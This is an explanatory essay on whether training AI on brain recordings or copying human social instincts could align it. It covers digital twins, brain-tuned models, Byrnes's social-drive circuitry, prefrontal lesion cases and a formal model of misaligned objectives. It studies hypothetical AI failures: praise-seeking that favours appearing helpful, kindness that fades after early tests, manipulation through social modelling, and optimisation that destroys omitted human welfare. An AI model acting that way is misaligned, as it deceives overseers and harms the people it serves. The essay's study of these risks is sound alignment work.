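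A digital twin is trained mainly on brain recordings, rather than on another task with recordings added, so it could pick up more of how the brain processes images. The mouse twin of Wang and colleagues learned from natural video but also predicted responses to noise patterns and still images. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* reports that a twin of mouse visual cortex also generalised to drifting striped patches and fields of moving dots. A model that had only memorised the neurons' responses to familiar videos could not have made these predictions.

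Part of the model also worked across animals. A twin has a core, which processes the video and is shared by all neurons, and a readout, which converts the core's output into each neuron's response. According to Mineault and colleagues, the team trained a core on about 66,000 neurons from eight mice. With this core, 16 minutes of recording from a new mouse gave the same performance as 76 minutes without it, so the core had evidently learned something that mouse brains have in common.

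Some of the twin's properties may still come from the model's design. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* notes that a twin placed the regions of the screen that neurons respond to closer to the centre than classical measurements did. The cause could be a bias in the model's architecture, or the twin could be more realistic than the classical method, which assumes that neurons respond linearly.

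Predicting how a mouse's neurons will respond to new videos is also different from making good decisions about those videos. To test whether a twin has inherited the brain's robustness, researchers would have to give it a task such as recognising objects and then attack the twin. When Mineault and colleagues reviewed the field in 2024, they knew of nobody who had trained a network to imitate neural data on a large scale and then tested it this way.

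They also estimated how much recording a good twin needs. They combined ten studies and extrapolated to the point where a twin would explain 80% of the variation that any model could explain. This came to about 3 hours for macaque V1, 8 hours for mouse V1 and 26 hours for macaque V4, a later visual area. A single session with current electrodes lasts 3 to 4 hours at most. The estimates are a best case, since nearly all the studies used still images and tested the twins on images similar to those in training.

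Twins of human brain areas are harder to build because researchers can rarely record single neurons in people. Mineault and colleagues suggest starting with a macaque twin and adjusting it with human scans. The result would still represent vision at a single point in time, put together from several animals. It wouldn't include how a brain changes as it learns. The critic of emulation research feared that developers would fill that gap with something less human.

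### Do recordings add anything to behaviour?

People can also tell researchers what they find similar. In a typical experiment, a person looks at three pictures and picks the odd one out. From many of these choices, researchers can build a map of which things people group together, much like the one Li and colleagues extracted from mice.

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) uses such choices in a method called AligNet. As Mineault and colleagues describe it, the researchers first adjust a teacher model until it makes human-like choices. The teacher then generates similarity judgements for a very large set of images, and the researchers train other vision models on those judgements. The mouse experiment used a predictive model in a similar way, but its original data came from neurons instead of human choices.

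The models trained this way generalised better from a few examples and performed better on unfamiliar kinds of images. On one of three sets of questions, their answers matched the majority's more often than individual people's answers matched each other's, which happened about 89% of the time. They improved less on fine distinctions between similar things. So a developer can make a vision model's similarity judgments more human-like, and gain some of the robustness that people hoped to get from brain data, without recording from a brain.

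Other behavioural data has had similar effects. Mineault and colleagues describe a dataset called ClickMe, in which people clicked on the parts of an image that mattered for recognising it. Networks trained to attend to the same parts were more resistant to one type of attack. They also better matched neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, although they hadn't been trained on neural recordings. If behavioural data alone can make a network more brain-like, a closer match to the brain doesn't prove that recordings are necessary.

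A developer might not need detailed human judgements. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026), a network learned to sort images into just eight broad classes derived from CLIP, a model that links images with text. The similarities between its representations of images agreed with human judgements better than those of every ready-made model in the comparison. Human language still influenced the classes somewhat through CLIP, but this training is very far from copying a brain.

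None of this evidence comes from a head-to-head test, which would train the same network on brain data and on behaviour, with the same budget for each. Mineault and colleagues say that recordings would have to either contain information that people's behaviour doesn't reveal or supply more useful information for the money. Overt behaviour carries about 10 bits per second by one estimate, and speech about 39. Electrodes inside the brain can reach about 10 bits per second, while fMRI reaches about 7 at best and needs an expensive scanner. Behaviour is also easy to collect from thousands of people online. Recordings will probably not be worth the cost for ordinary tasks such as recognising objects, but they might be when people can't or won't say what they think.

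### A U-shaped curve

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, found that models with high or low representational alignment with people were better at few-shot learning than models in the middle. Few-shot learning is learning a new category from a handful of examples, and it depends heavily on having a suitable prior. A more human-like representation is therefore not always better, contrary to the assumption so far.

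They explain this with a thought experiment about a teacher and a student. The teacher sees a new object and describes it by answering questions such as "Is it more like a wolf than like a cat?" The student uses the answers to work out where the object belongs in its own scheme of similarities. If the two disagree about similarity with probability $\varepsilon$, the student is in the position of someone who receives messages over a faulty line that reverses each answer with that probability. The useful information in each answer, in bits, is

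$$C(\varepsilon) = 1 + \varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

and the number of answers the student needs grows in proportion to $1/C$. Some values of the formula show the shape:

| Agreement between teacher and student | Useful bits per answer | Answers needed, relative to full agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 5.3 |
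| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |
| 25% | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |

In this theory, low alignment helps only because the disagreement is systematic. At 10% agreement, the student can learn almost everything by assuming the opposite of each answer, as long as it knows that the teacher is nearly always "wrong". At 50% agreement, the student can learn nothing from the answers.

To test the prediction, Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 computer vision models with more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. The U-shape appeared for learning from a few examples and for recognising objects in unfamiliar styles such as sketches. The pattern was similar for natural photographs that fool most networks. By one measure of alignment, the five most human-like models classified 60% of these photographs correctly, compared with 10% for the five closest to average alignment and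 31% for the five least human-like. Alignment predicted about 20% of the variation in how well models learned from a single example, and less when the test images were of clothing or handwritten digits.

The left side of the curve is harder to interpret than the right. In the theory, the worst point is 50% agreement, but the researchers measured distance from the average model, which need not be at 50%. The least aligned models may also have other things in common. All the models in the BEiT family had very low alignment and learned well from few examples, possibly because of how their developers trained them.

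The result resembles the valley argument because the middle of the range does worst and moving a little closer to people can make things worse. But it doesn't measure Eth's curve, because the two graphs plot different things. All 491 models are de novo AI, so they would all sit at the far left of Eth's graph, and they differ only in how closely their judgements of images match people's. The far left of the theoretical U, by contrast, represents a system that disagrees with people almost all the time.

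The vertical axes also differ, because few-shot learning is an ability, not a measure of safety. Messiness and the late arrival of human values together produce the dip in Eth's curve, and neither plays any part in the image experiments. The U-shape does support a narrower warning for anyone who trains on brain data. A modest increase in similarity to people may bring no benefit, so researchers have to measure how the system generalises as well as how human-like it has become.

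### Language and moral judgement

Vision is far from the goals and conduct that alignment is about, but speech is a little closer because it carries meaning. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (2024), speech models trained on fMRI scans of people listening to stories improved on tasks that involve meaning, without losing their basic speech abilities. Mineault and colleagues add that the effect appeared in three families of models, which also came to rely less on low-level features of the sound. The choice of brain area probably matters. According to the 2024 paper, the models improved on meaning while keeping their speech abilities because the training used both the auditory cortex and later language areas, and the auditory cortex alone would probably not have improved their grasp of meaning.

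Later work suggests that the models learn something about the brain and not just about the scanner. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) trained language models on fMRI and then used them to predict recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain, which track much faster changes than fMRI does. The fMRI training improved these predictions too, which is good evidence that what the models learned carries over from one kind of measurement to another. But predicting brain recordings better doesn't show that the models understand ambiguous requests better.

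A better grasp of meaning could still help with alignment, since a system has to understand an instruction before it can follow it. But large language models already learn a lot about meaning from text. Mineault and colleagues expect that improving on them would take at least tens of hours of high-quality recordings from each person, and ideally hundreds. Each voxel in an fMRI scan also averages the activity of tens of thousands of neurons, so many different models can fit the same scans equally well.

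Karpov, Cho and colleagues made a more direct attempt in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (2024). They used fMRI scans of people who read short stories about moral, immoral and neutral actions and rated each action on a four-point scale. They trained four fairly small language models on these scans, on a set of written moral questions, or on both, producing more than 1,000 variants.

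The brain data didn't reliably help. Models trained on both sources answered the moral questions no better than models trained on the questions alone. The training also didn't significantly improve the models' predictions of brain activity. For the largest model, the correlation between predicted and measured activity was 0.271 before training and 0.273 after training on both sources. The models matched regions linked to moral reasoning no better than visual regions, which were included as a control. Karpov et al. and Mineault et al. both suspect that there was too little data, so the experiment doesn't rule out the approach.

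Work on social judgement has also begun. *The One Where They Brain-Tune for Social Cognition* (2025) trained models on scans of a brain region involved in understanding other people, recorded while people watched the television series *Friends*. In a test of recognising emotions, only sadness improved significantly on one standard score, and accuracy at recognising sadness fell. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes training large general-purpose models on human brain data. It argues that statistics from groups of people could be enough even if each person's signals are noisy. Better alignment with human values is a hoped-for benefit, but this is a proposal, not a finding.

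Even if such a project produced a model that could predict exactly how people's brains respond to a cruel act, that ability would not by itself make the model averse to cruelty. The model could usefully identify what people find cruel, and might do so sensibly in cases nobody had tested. But con artists also need to know what other people feel, and the *Friends* paper warns that better models of social cognition could make AI better at manipulating people.

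In experiments so far, training on brain recordings has given systems priors about what looks alike, which changes to an image to ignore, and what a sentence means. None of these experiments shows that a system inherited human values. If Byrnes is right, anyone hoping to copy human values would have to look for them in the Steering Subsystem instead of the cortex.

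## Could human social instincts be identified and built in?

Byrnes argues that people care about each other because of circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. If he is right, researchers could try to work out what those circuits compute and code the same computation into an AI system's reward function, the rule that scores the system's situation as good or bad. A partial copy of the brain might then have some human concern for others, in which case one of the valley argument's two assumptions would be false.

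### How the Steering Subsystem trains the rest

Byrnes's Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Genes determine its learning rules and rough layout, but early in life its output is useless to the animal. The Steering Subsystem handles reactions that must work from birth and trains the Learning Subsystem with rewards and other signals. In a deliberately oversimplified example, Byrnes imagines a squirrel's brainstem rewarding it for burying nuts and a person's brainstem rewarding high social status. Two similar learning algorithms would then develop very different habits, just as one machine-learning algorithm can learn either chess or Go.

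Some of Byrnes's evidence is that brains process sensory input twice. Mice run from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a diving bird. He argues that evolution couldn't have wired this reaction to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its categories during life and the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will represent a bird. The brainstem has its own visual area, the superior colliculus, which can detect a few fixed patterns without learning. In fruit flies, smell signals similarly go both to a learning centre, the mushroom body, and to a separate area, the lateral horn.

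Byrnes also cites the relative size of the telencephalon, a region made up mostly of the cortex and striatum. It takes up 87% of the brain in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs. These figures are consistent with the idea that flexible behaviour needs a large Learning Subsystem, but they are also consistent with a large cortex full of innate, specialised modules.

Asterisk also cites a 2023 *Nature* paper in which Fei Chen and colleagues reported that the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contain a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types. A general-purpose learning system might need few specialised parts, while a system that teaches it many things specific to one species would need many of them. The inference is indirect, because these regions also regulate the body, which may require many cell types as well.

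Songbirds are a more direct example of brains that produce their own teaching signals. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons signal whether each note came closer to the memorised song or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. A brain can therefore calculate a reward from something it has learned and change that calculation depending on who is present, and Byrnes's account of social instincts requires both abilities.

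The most disputed part of the model is the claim that the cortex starts nearly blank. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (January 2026), Byrnes says that the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly and the brain researcher Jeff Hawkins would probably agree with most of it. He expects strong disagreement from evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think that evolution gave the mind specialised modules. Other researchers compare evolution to the pretraining of a neural network, which would leave the cortex with useful skills from the start. The dispute matters to developers because, if some social understanding is innate to the cortex, copying the Steering Subsystem would not capture it, whereas copying the cortex would.

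### What a copied cortex would lack

In Byrnes's model, the cortex learns by predicting sensory input. It can become very good at predicting what people feel without gaining any reason to want them to feel well. He compares this to MuZero, a program that learns games from rewards and would keep acting at random forever if its reward were always zero. He notes that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that coordinate parenting, sociability and aggression. Some highly capable people lack ordinary social emotions, which suggests to him that intelligence doesn't depend on those emotions.

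Hawkins draws a more reassuring conclusion from a similar picture of the brain. He thinks a machine built on the cortex's principles would not be dangerous, because a cortex has no goals of its own. Byrnes answers that nobody plans to build a cortex by itself. Developers have to attach a reward function to get useful work out of it, and they may well choose a convenient one, such as an increase in a company's bank balance. They would probably also include curiosity and a tendency to pay attention to human language, because these help a system learn, but nothing would force them to include sympathy. Copying the cortex would therefore reproduce human capability without kindness, and whoever wrote the reward function would determine the system's goals.

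A copy of an adult's cortex might not avoid this problem, even though it would contain decades of learned affection and conscience. Byrnes holds that a learned desire lasts only as long as it predicts reward. If he is right, the copy might start out with its donor's kindness and lose it while learning from a different reward function. Developers who tested it only in its first days would see the donor's values and might assume they were permanent.

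### Controlled AGI and social-instinct AGI

Byrnes describes two routes to making brain-like AGI safe. In "controlled AGI", developers choose a goal for the system, such as doing whatever its supervisor asks or designing a better solar cell without causing a catastrophe, and then choose rewards and training to produce it. In "social-instinct AGI", developers work out which innate drives lead people to behave altruistically and install those drives, improving them if possible. Their confidence comes from understanding how the system's goals formed, even if they can't say exactly what the goals are.

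Byrnes is somewhat more optimistic about the feasibility of social-instinct AGI than of controlled AGI, because human social instincts sometimes produce altruism, whereas nature contains no example of a controlled AGI. But he recommends research on both. The two approaches can also overlap. Developers of a controlled system might add social instincts to protect against unforeseen behaviour, and developers of a social-instinct system would still want ways to inspect and correct it.

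The idea has attracted interest outside Byrnes's work. According to Asterisk, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has become more optimistic about alignment because of the maternal instinct, which lets a baby strongly influence a much more capable mother. Asterisk also says that Byrnes's model has little to contribute to AI safety if large language models can reach general intelligence without separate learning and steering systems.

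### From a friend's pain to a lasting motive

To install a social instinct, developers need to know how it works. Byrnes (2024) proposes a mechanism in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. Suppose Anna is walking home and thinking about dinner when her friend Ben cuts his hand.

Anna's brainstem has crude innate detectors for faces, voices and the way people walk. One responds to Ben and switches on a signal that Byrnes calls "thinking of a conspecific", meaning a member of the same species. Her eyes and attention turn to Ben, and the thoughts in her cortex shift from dinner to him.

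Her Steering Subsystem still can't access what she knows about Ben. The cortex learned its concepts from scratch, so the Steering Subsystem receives only unlabelled patterns of activity. Connecting such patterns to what they stand for is called the symbol grounding problem. Byrnes's solution relies on what he calls short-term predictors, small learning circuits mostly in the striatum and amygdala. Each one receives activity from the cortex and learns from its errors to predict a particular innate signal, such as displeasure. Over the years, one of Anna's predictors has learned which patterns in her cortex accompany her own displeasure.

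Normally, Anna's sense of how she feels must match the signals from her own body. Byrnes proposes that the conspecific signal suspends this requirement for a fraction of a second. The areas of her cortex that represent feelings then settle on whatever pattern best fits her other thoughts, which are about Ben and his bleeding hand. This pattern resembles the one that accompanies her own pain, so the displeasure predictor fires.

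The predictor doesn't learn during this moment. If it did, it would gradually stop responding to Ben's pain, because no pain follows in Anna's own body. This combination of attention and selective learning, the most distinctive part of the proposal, lets the Steering Subsystem use Anna's experience of her own feelings to interpret someone else's.

The Steering Subsystem now has a displeasure signal and a signal that Anna is thinking of another person, and it combines them into a signal that this person seems to be suffering. Its effect on Anna depends on whether she regards Ben as a friend or an enemy, and on her arousal, which reflects how much is at stake for her in dealing with him. A simplified formula, not Byrnes's own, shows how the parts fit together:

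$$R = g \times a \times f \times p$$

Here $R$ is Anna's reward, and $g$ is 1 if the conspecific signal is on and 0 if it is off. Arousal, $a$, runs from 0 to 1. The friend–enemy value, $f$, runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, and $p$ runs from −1 if the other person seems greatly distressed to 1 if they seem delighted. With $a = 0.5$, $f = 0.8$ and $p = -1$, Anna's reward is −0.4, so Ben's pain is unpleasant for her. If Ben were an enemy with $f = -0.8$, his pain would give her a reward of 0.4.

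The reward then changes what Anna wants. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes defines a desire as a learned concept that was active just before a reward and came to seem good in itself. If Ben's recovery repeatedly brings Anna relief or pleasure, she comes to want him to be well. Because the predictors also respond to thoughts, she can feel bad about his injury after he has gone home, and the idea of visiting him can appeal to her before she does it. She may later generalize the feeling into a principle, such as that nobody should suffer needlessly. Byrnes thinks sympathy and the wish for approval are probably the drives that contribute most to such moral judgements.

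Batson (2009) argues in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* that sympathy produces a motive whose ultimate goal is the other person's welfare, rather than relief from one's own bad feelings. Byrnes's account is compatible with this, because Anna's desire can be about Ben even though the reward that trained it occurs in her own brain.

The account also allows Anna to end her discomfort without helping Ben. Bandaging his hand might raise $p$ from −1 to 0, but looking away and thinking about dinner would set $g$ to 0 and work just as well. Byrnes expects people to be tempted to do this, and also to decide that a suffering person is unimportant, an enemy or not quite a person. The puzzle for him is why anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that anxiety, love and a general drive to think about other people hold their attention. People also enjoy imagining that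 others will admire their compassion.

### Sympathy and approval from the same circuit

The wish for admiration might seem to require a circuit of its own, but Byrnes thinks that the one behind sympathy can produce it. When Ben looks Anna in the eye, her brainstem responds strongly, and Ben is very likely to be thinking about her at that moment. If he seems pleased, he is probably pleased with her. After many such moments, Anna comes to want Ben to think well of her. Byrnes divides the circuit's rewards into four kinds:

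| | The other person is not thinking about me | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: I want them to be happy | Approval reward: I want them to like and admire me |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: I want them to suffer | Provocation reward: I want to pick fights with them |

Byrnes thinks approval reward explains much of people's interest in status and their willingness to follow social norms. How strongly a person feels it compared with sympathy depends partly on when the circuit fires. Someone who reacts strongly to eye contact but hardly notices people in the background will mostly learn to want approval, while someone who reacts to people in the background but avoids eye contact will mostly learn sympathy.

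The same reward code could therefore produce quite different characters. A system that was praised throughout its training might learn to seek praise more than to care about people, and then prefer looking helpful to being helpful. Developers would have to choose a system's training experiences as carefully as its reward function.

A reader of *Social drives 2*, Byrnes's essay on approval reward, questioned whether the drive can explain why people punish those who break norms. Punishing a liar earns approval only if others already understand punishment as a sign that someone values honesty, so the practice needs another origin. Byrnes replied that it could come from ordinary conflicts of interest. If two sisters want different dinners, each makes the other's evening a little worse, and the friend–enemy value shifts towards enemy. Everyone learns from such quarrels that people get angry at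 those who do what they dislike. Someone can then show support for a norm by getting angry at anyone who breaks it. The reader found this plausible, but Byrnes hadn't worked out how a conflict changes the friend–enemy value.

### How well supported is the mechanism?

Byrnes is very confident about the innate detectors and the short-term predictors, fairly confident about how the brain reads other people's feelings, and much less confident about the particular circuit for compassion and spite. He places the friend–enemy value in two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, by analogy with the cells that control hunger and fullness. As far as he knows, nobody has found these groups. The latest version of the paper, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), is still a preprint, and its evidence comes mostly from fitting together findings about separate parts of the brain.

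Some behavioural studies fit parts of the proposal. In experiments that Byrnes cites, rats chose the arm of a maze that benefited another rat, and freed trapped rats only when they felt friendly towards them. He acknowledges the simpler explanation that rats may find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding without reading its feelings. Fiske (2009), in *From Dehumanization and Objectification, to Rehumanization*, argues that people must recognise a mind in someone before they can empathise. This fits Byrnes's requirement that the conspecific signal be on, though many other theories would also predict it.

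In an experiment by psychologists at the University of Southern California, participants came to care more about someone whose joy had become linked to their own rewards, and the effect lasted after the rewards stopped. Byrnes similarly suggests that we gradually come to see people more as friends when they lead to good things for us. But the experiment doesn't identify the brain circuit responsible, and ordinary conditioning might explain the result.

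Other observations are harder to reconcile with the model. A reader of *Social drives 1* pointed out that people can feel compassion for an injured enemy soldier while still opposing his side, and that a close friend's success can feel threatening. Byrnes has suggested in another exchange that we can switch rapidly between seeing someone as a friend and as an enemy, depending on what we notice about them. That might explain the soldier, whose wound could draw attention away from his uniform. But such switching makes the model harder to test unless researchers can measure the friend–enemy value separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

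The AI researcher Beren Millidge questions whether empathy needs a special mechanism. In a passage that Byrnes quotes in *Against empathy-by-default*, he argues that empathy follows naturally from the way brains learn to predict reward, so evolution didn't have to select it for its social benefits. In his view, a brain that has learned that its own pain is bad would extend this to the similar-looking pain of others. Byrnes replies that the two situations aren't very similar, and that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta.

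If Millidge is right, developers might get some empathy from an ordinary learning system without copying anything from the hypothalamus, but on Byrnes's account any such empathy would fade as the system learned that other people's pain doesn't hurt it. Researchers could test part of this disagreement by training simple artificial agents without the proposed circuit and checking whether early signs of empathy survive further learning.

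### Are social instincts simple enough to copy?

Researchers have already found some social drives in the hypothalamus. *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, a 2025 *Nature* paper from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, examines the need for company in mice. Asterisk reports that isolation produces an unpleasant state resembling loneliness, which makes mice seek company and interact more when they find it. The researchers identified one group of neurons active during isolation and another active during reunion. They also found that mice need touch to satisfy the drive.

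The need for company works rather like hunger, building up during isolation and falling with contact. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to write a social drive in code, because a programmer could represent it with a single variable. But an AI system with only this drive would seek company without caring how people felt. Byrnes regards loneliness as separate from the circuit behind sympathy. Another difficulty is that touch plays a role, so developers of a system without a body would have to decide what counts as contact.

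Research on voles suggests that small biological changes can have large social effects. Meadow voles don't usually form lasting pairs, but when Lim and colleagues (2004) added a receptor for the hormone vasopressin to the forebrains of males, the males showed a stronger preference for their partners. The change involved a single gene, but it worked in a brain that could already recognise individuals and learn from rewards. Giving an artificial system the equivalent of one receptor would achieve nothing unless the system had those abilities too. The experiment is evidence that social preferences can be adjusted, but not that a whole social instinct is simple.

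Another vole experiment shows that a well-known part may not be essential. Prairie voles do form lasting pairs, and researchers had long thought that these bonds depended on the receptor for oxytocin, another hormone. Berendzen and colleagues (2023) produced prairie voles without this receptor, and the animals still bonded. Other pathways may support bonding in normal voles, or may take over when the receptor is missing from the start of development. A designer who copied only the oxytocin pathway could therefore leave out whatever makes bonding work without it. However, a drive supported by several pathways might survive an imperfect copy. Both experiments studied attachment to a partner, which is quite different from concern for people in general.

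Besides sympathy and approval, Byrnes's list of social drives includes play, love, loneliness and a wish to be feared. He thinks these drives arise from many interacting circuits. Asterisk reports that his model may require hundreds or even thousands of predictors. Developers wouldn't have to copy what the predictors have learned, but they would have to decide which signals to predict, which parts of the system to use as inputs and when to let each predictor learn. Byrnes doubts that researchers will understand all of this circuitry. He thinks it is more realistic to hope they will understand something like the 20% that produces 80% of human social behaviour.

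Even a well-understood circuit may be difficult to improve. Byrnes once said he would be surprised if the circuit behind jealousy and schadenfreude overlapped much with the one behind compassion for friends. If the two were separate, developers could weaken one and strengthen the other. But his 2024 proposal derives both compassion and schadenfreude from a single circuit, with the friend–enemy value determining which one a person feels. A programmer could prevent that value from falling below zero, so that the system never enjoyed anyone's suffering. However, Byrnes thinks people enforce norms by treating those who break them as enemies, and a system that couldn't do so might be less willing to oppose a cheat or a bully. He similarly worries that weakening jealousy could weaken the sense of fairness, because the two may share origins.

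### Human drives in a non-human life

The main objection to social-instinct AGI is that human drives produce human values only under the conditions of a human life. A child has a human body, depends on caregivers for years and grows up in a society of people with roughly equal abilities. An AI system might have none of these conditions, so it could learn different values from the same reward signals.

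Byrnes agrees that experience matters. People raised in different cultures develop different ideas of a good life, and extreme neglect in childhood can do terrible damage. But he thinks a loving upbringing would not be enough without the right drives, since chimpanzees raised as family members sometimes badly injure the people who raised them. His proposal therefore requires both suitable instincts and suitable experience. The computational neuroscientist David Jilk and his colleagues, including O'Reilly, have similarly proposed installing human-like social drives first and then raising the system in a human family.

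Byrnes responds to the claim that AI needs a human body to be intelligent by pointing out that the writer Christopher Nolan won acclaim despite lifelong quadriplegia. If intelligence does depend on some aspect of having a body, he thinks developers could give an AI system a virtual body, a robot body or simulated hormones. This is a good answer about intelligence but a less convincing one about sympathy, because in Byrnes's mechanism, the predictor that detects another person's distress learns from the system's own distress. If the system's displeasure came from low battery power or failed calculations, its predictor might respond poorly to grief or physical pain. Its developers would need to give it internal states that correspond to human feelings, as well as a human rule for reacting to them.

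Even people make a milder version of this mistake. Byrnes notes that someone who feels sympathy may want others to be in situations he would like, whether or not they would enjoy them. An AI system's preferences could differ from ours much more than people's preferences differ from each other's.

The conspecific signal raises a similar problem, because an AI system is not human. Developers would have to build detectors that classify people as the system's fellow creatures, and decide whether other AI systems should count as well. The system could ignore some people's suffering if the detectors were too narrow, or might make sacrifices for things that can't suffer if they were too broad. Humans also make the second mistake, and Byrnes gives concern for the welfare of teddy bears as a deliberately silly example.

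A human upbringing would also be slow. If a brain-like system ran a thousand times faster than a person, it could go through 20 years' worth of experience in about a week. But if its training required 5,000 hours of live interaction with people, those hours alone would take about 30 weeks, and developers might need to repeat them for every new version. Byrnes expects companies that skipped this stage to have a strong competitive advantage. He suggests that a system could learn mostly by watching videos of people. Developers could speed up the videos and label which characters deserve admiration. A reader objected that babies learn much better from social interaction than from watching.

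The labelling idea also relies on Byrnes's earlier account, in *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, of why people imitate those they admire. In June 2026 he added a note to that essay saying that little of it was still worth reading. The general idea of learning from admired people may still hold, but nobody could yet use it as a specification for training.

Developers could predict how an AI system would act from ordinary human behaviour if the system resembled people in every relevant respect. Byrnes doesn't expect any social-instinct AGI to be that similar, because its drives will be incomplete and its life will be unusual. Developers would instead need a theory of how particular drives and experiences combine to produce moral intuitions, and he says nobody has written one yet.

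## What happens when only some human drives are inherited?

An AI system derived from the brain might lack a human drive that protects other people, such as sympathy. It might have a drive that endangers them, such as spite or the wish to dominate, because its developers copied harmful drives along with good ones. Or it might have every human drive but in unusual proportions, so that it cared far more about approval, for instance, than about anyone's welfare.

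Medicine provides some evidence about missing drives, because brain damage has left a few people with little social emotion but a largely normal intellect.

### People without normal social emotion

Psychopathy is the best-known example of intelligence without ordinary concern for others. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* describes it as a developmental disorder that involves callous, manipulative, self-centred and impulsive behaviour. Poor empathy and problems in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, may both play a central role. But the diagnosis describes behaviour and doesn't identify what the brain lacks, so injuries to a known region make a clearer comparison.

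In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues reported on two people, aged 20 and 23 at follow-up, who had suffered damage to this region in early childhood. Their basic cognitive abilities were normal. However, according to *The role of medial prefrontal cortex in early social cognition*, the early damage was associated with stealing, violence against people and property, and moral reasoning far below the level expected for their age. They approached moral dilemmas mainly from their own point of view.

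People who suffered similar damage as adults were also insensitive to the future consequences of their actions, and their bodies also didn't react normally to the prospect of punishment. But damage in childhood had a much more severe effect on social behaviour. One explanation is that the adults had learned how to treat other people before the injury. If that is right, an AI system that lacked a drive from the start of its training might turn out worse than one that lost the drive later.

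Later reports fit this picture, but they are also very small. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* (Boes, Grafft and colleagues, 2011) describes one 14-year-old boy with neurological and psychiatric problems whose left ventromedial prefrontal cortex had been malformed since birth. *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* describes one patient with a frontal injury from childhood who had good verbal memory but was very impulsive and socially disinhibited, and did poorly at work. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* also cites two studies in which earlier damage led to milder cognitive problems but more severe social and moral ones.

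These cases support the emulation research critic's view that ability needs fewer of the brain's features than humane conduct does. But the patients kept only some kinds of ability. They ignored future consequences, which made them poor planners, and much of their antisocial behaviour seems impulsive. None of them resembled the AI system that people worry about, which would plan very well without caring about anyone.

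The injuries are also an imperfect model of a machine with only some human drives because they damaged the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which belongs to Byrnes's Learning Subsystem. The patients therefore probably still had the innate drives of the hypothalamus and brainstem, but may have lacked a region of cortex that helps people learn from those drives. A developer could copy the whole Steering Subsystem correctly and still get an antisocial system if the artificial cortex attached to it couldn't use its signals.

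A growing brain reorganises itself around an injury, and other people respond to the injured child's behaviour, so the adult's character reflects much more than the missing tissue. An injury in adulthood removes a part that the mind has already used to learn. An AI system that never had the part would match neither case exactly. Its developers could also retrain it or add the part later, whereas the patients with prefrontal damage didn't respond to attempts to change their behaviour.

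Case reports may exaggerate the danger, since doctors are more likely to write about patients who behave badly. *Neurobiological Correlates in Forensic Assessment* notes that people with prefrontal damage are aggressive more often than people without it, but that nobody can yet predict whether such damage will lead to crime. Some people with the same injuries as offenders don't behave as the offenders did.

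*Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* suggests that the effects of early prefrontal damage may appear only years later, when the brain has matured and social life has become more demanding. Similarly, an AI system missing a drive might behave well in simple tests but badly once it had more responsibility.

### An objective that leaves something out

None of these patients had unusual power or skill, so they can't show what a very capable system would do if it had no concern for something that people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) approaches that question mathematically. It describes the world as a list of attributes that people value, with limited resources forcing trade-offs between them. The AI system's objective counts only some of the attributes, and the system keeps changing the world until its score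 is as close to the maximum as it can get.

If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective provably ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, and increase its score, so the world would not yet be in its final state.

This need not be a disaster, because the minimum might be tolerable. A second theorem gives the conditions under which people's situation eventually falls below any level one cares to name. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. The first condition holds, for example, if three things are true:

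- each attribute adds value and uses resources independently of the others
- the value it adds per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows
- raising it never becomes almost free.

The following example has invented numbers but meets these requirements. People value being pleased with an AI system, $a$, and their own long-term welfare, $w$, which is negative if they are suffering. The overall value to them, $U$, and the limit on resources are

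$$U = 2 - e^{-a} - e^{-w}, \qquad a + w \le 4$$

Each further unit of either good adds less than the one before. Suppose developers have copied the wish for approval but not sympathy, so the system tries only to increase $a$. It starts in the first row of the table and moves down:

| How pleased people are ($a$) | Their welfare ($w$) | Overall value ($U$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.73 |
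| 4 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 6 | −2 | −5.39 |
| 8 | −4 | −52.60 |

People benefit at first, so an early evaluation would look like a success. After the second row, each gain in approval removes more welfare than it adds, and welfare keeps falling until it reaches its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find a similar pattern in a model of a system that recommends online content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the system's objective includes only two of these. Whichever two the designer chooses, the system eventually does more harm than good.

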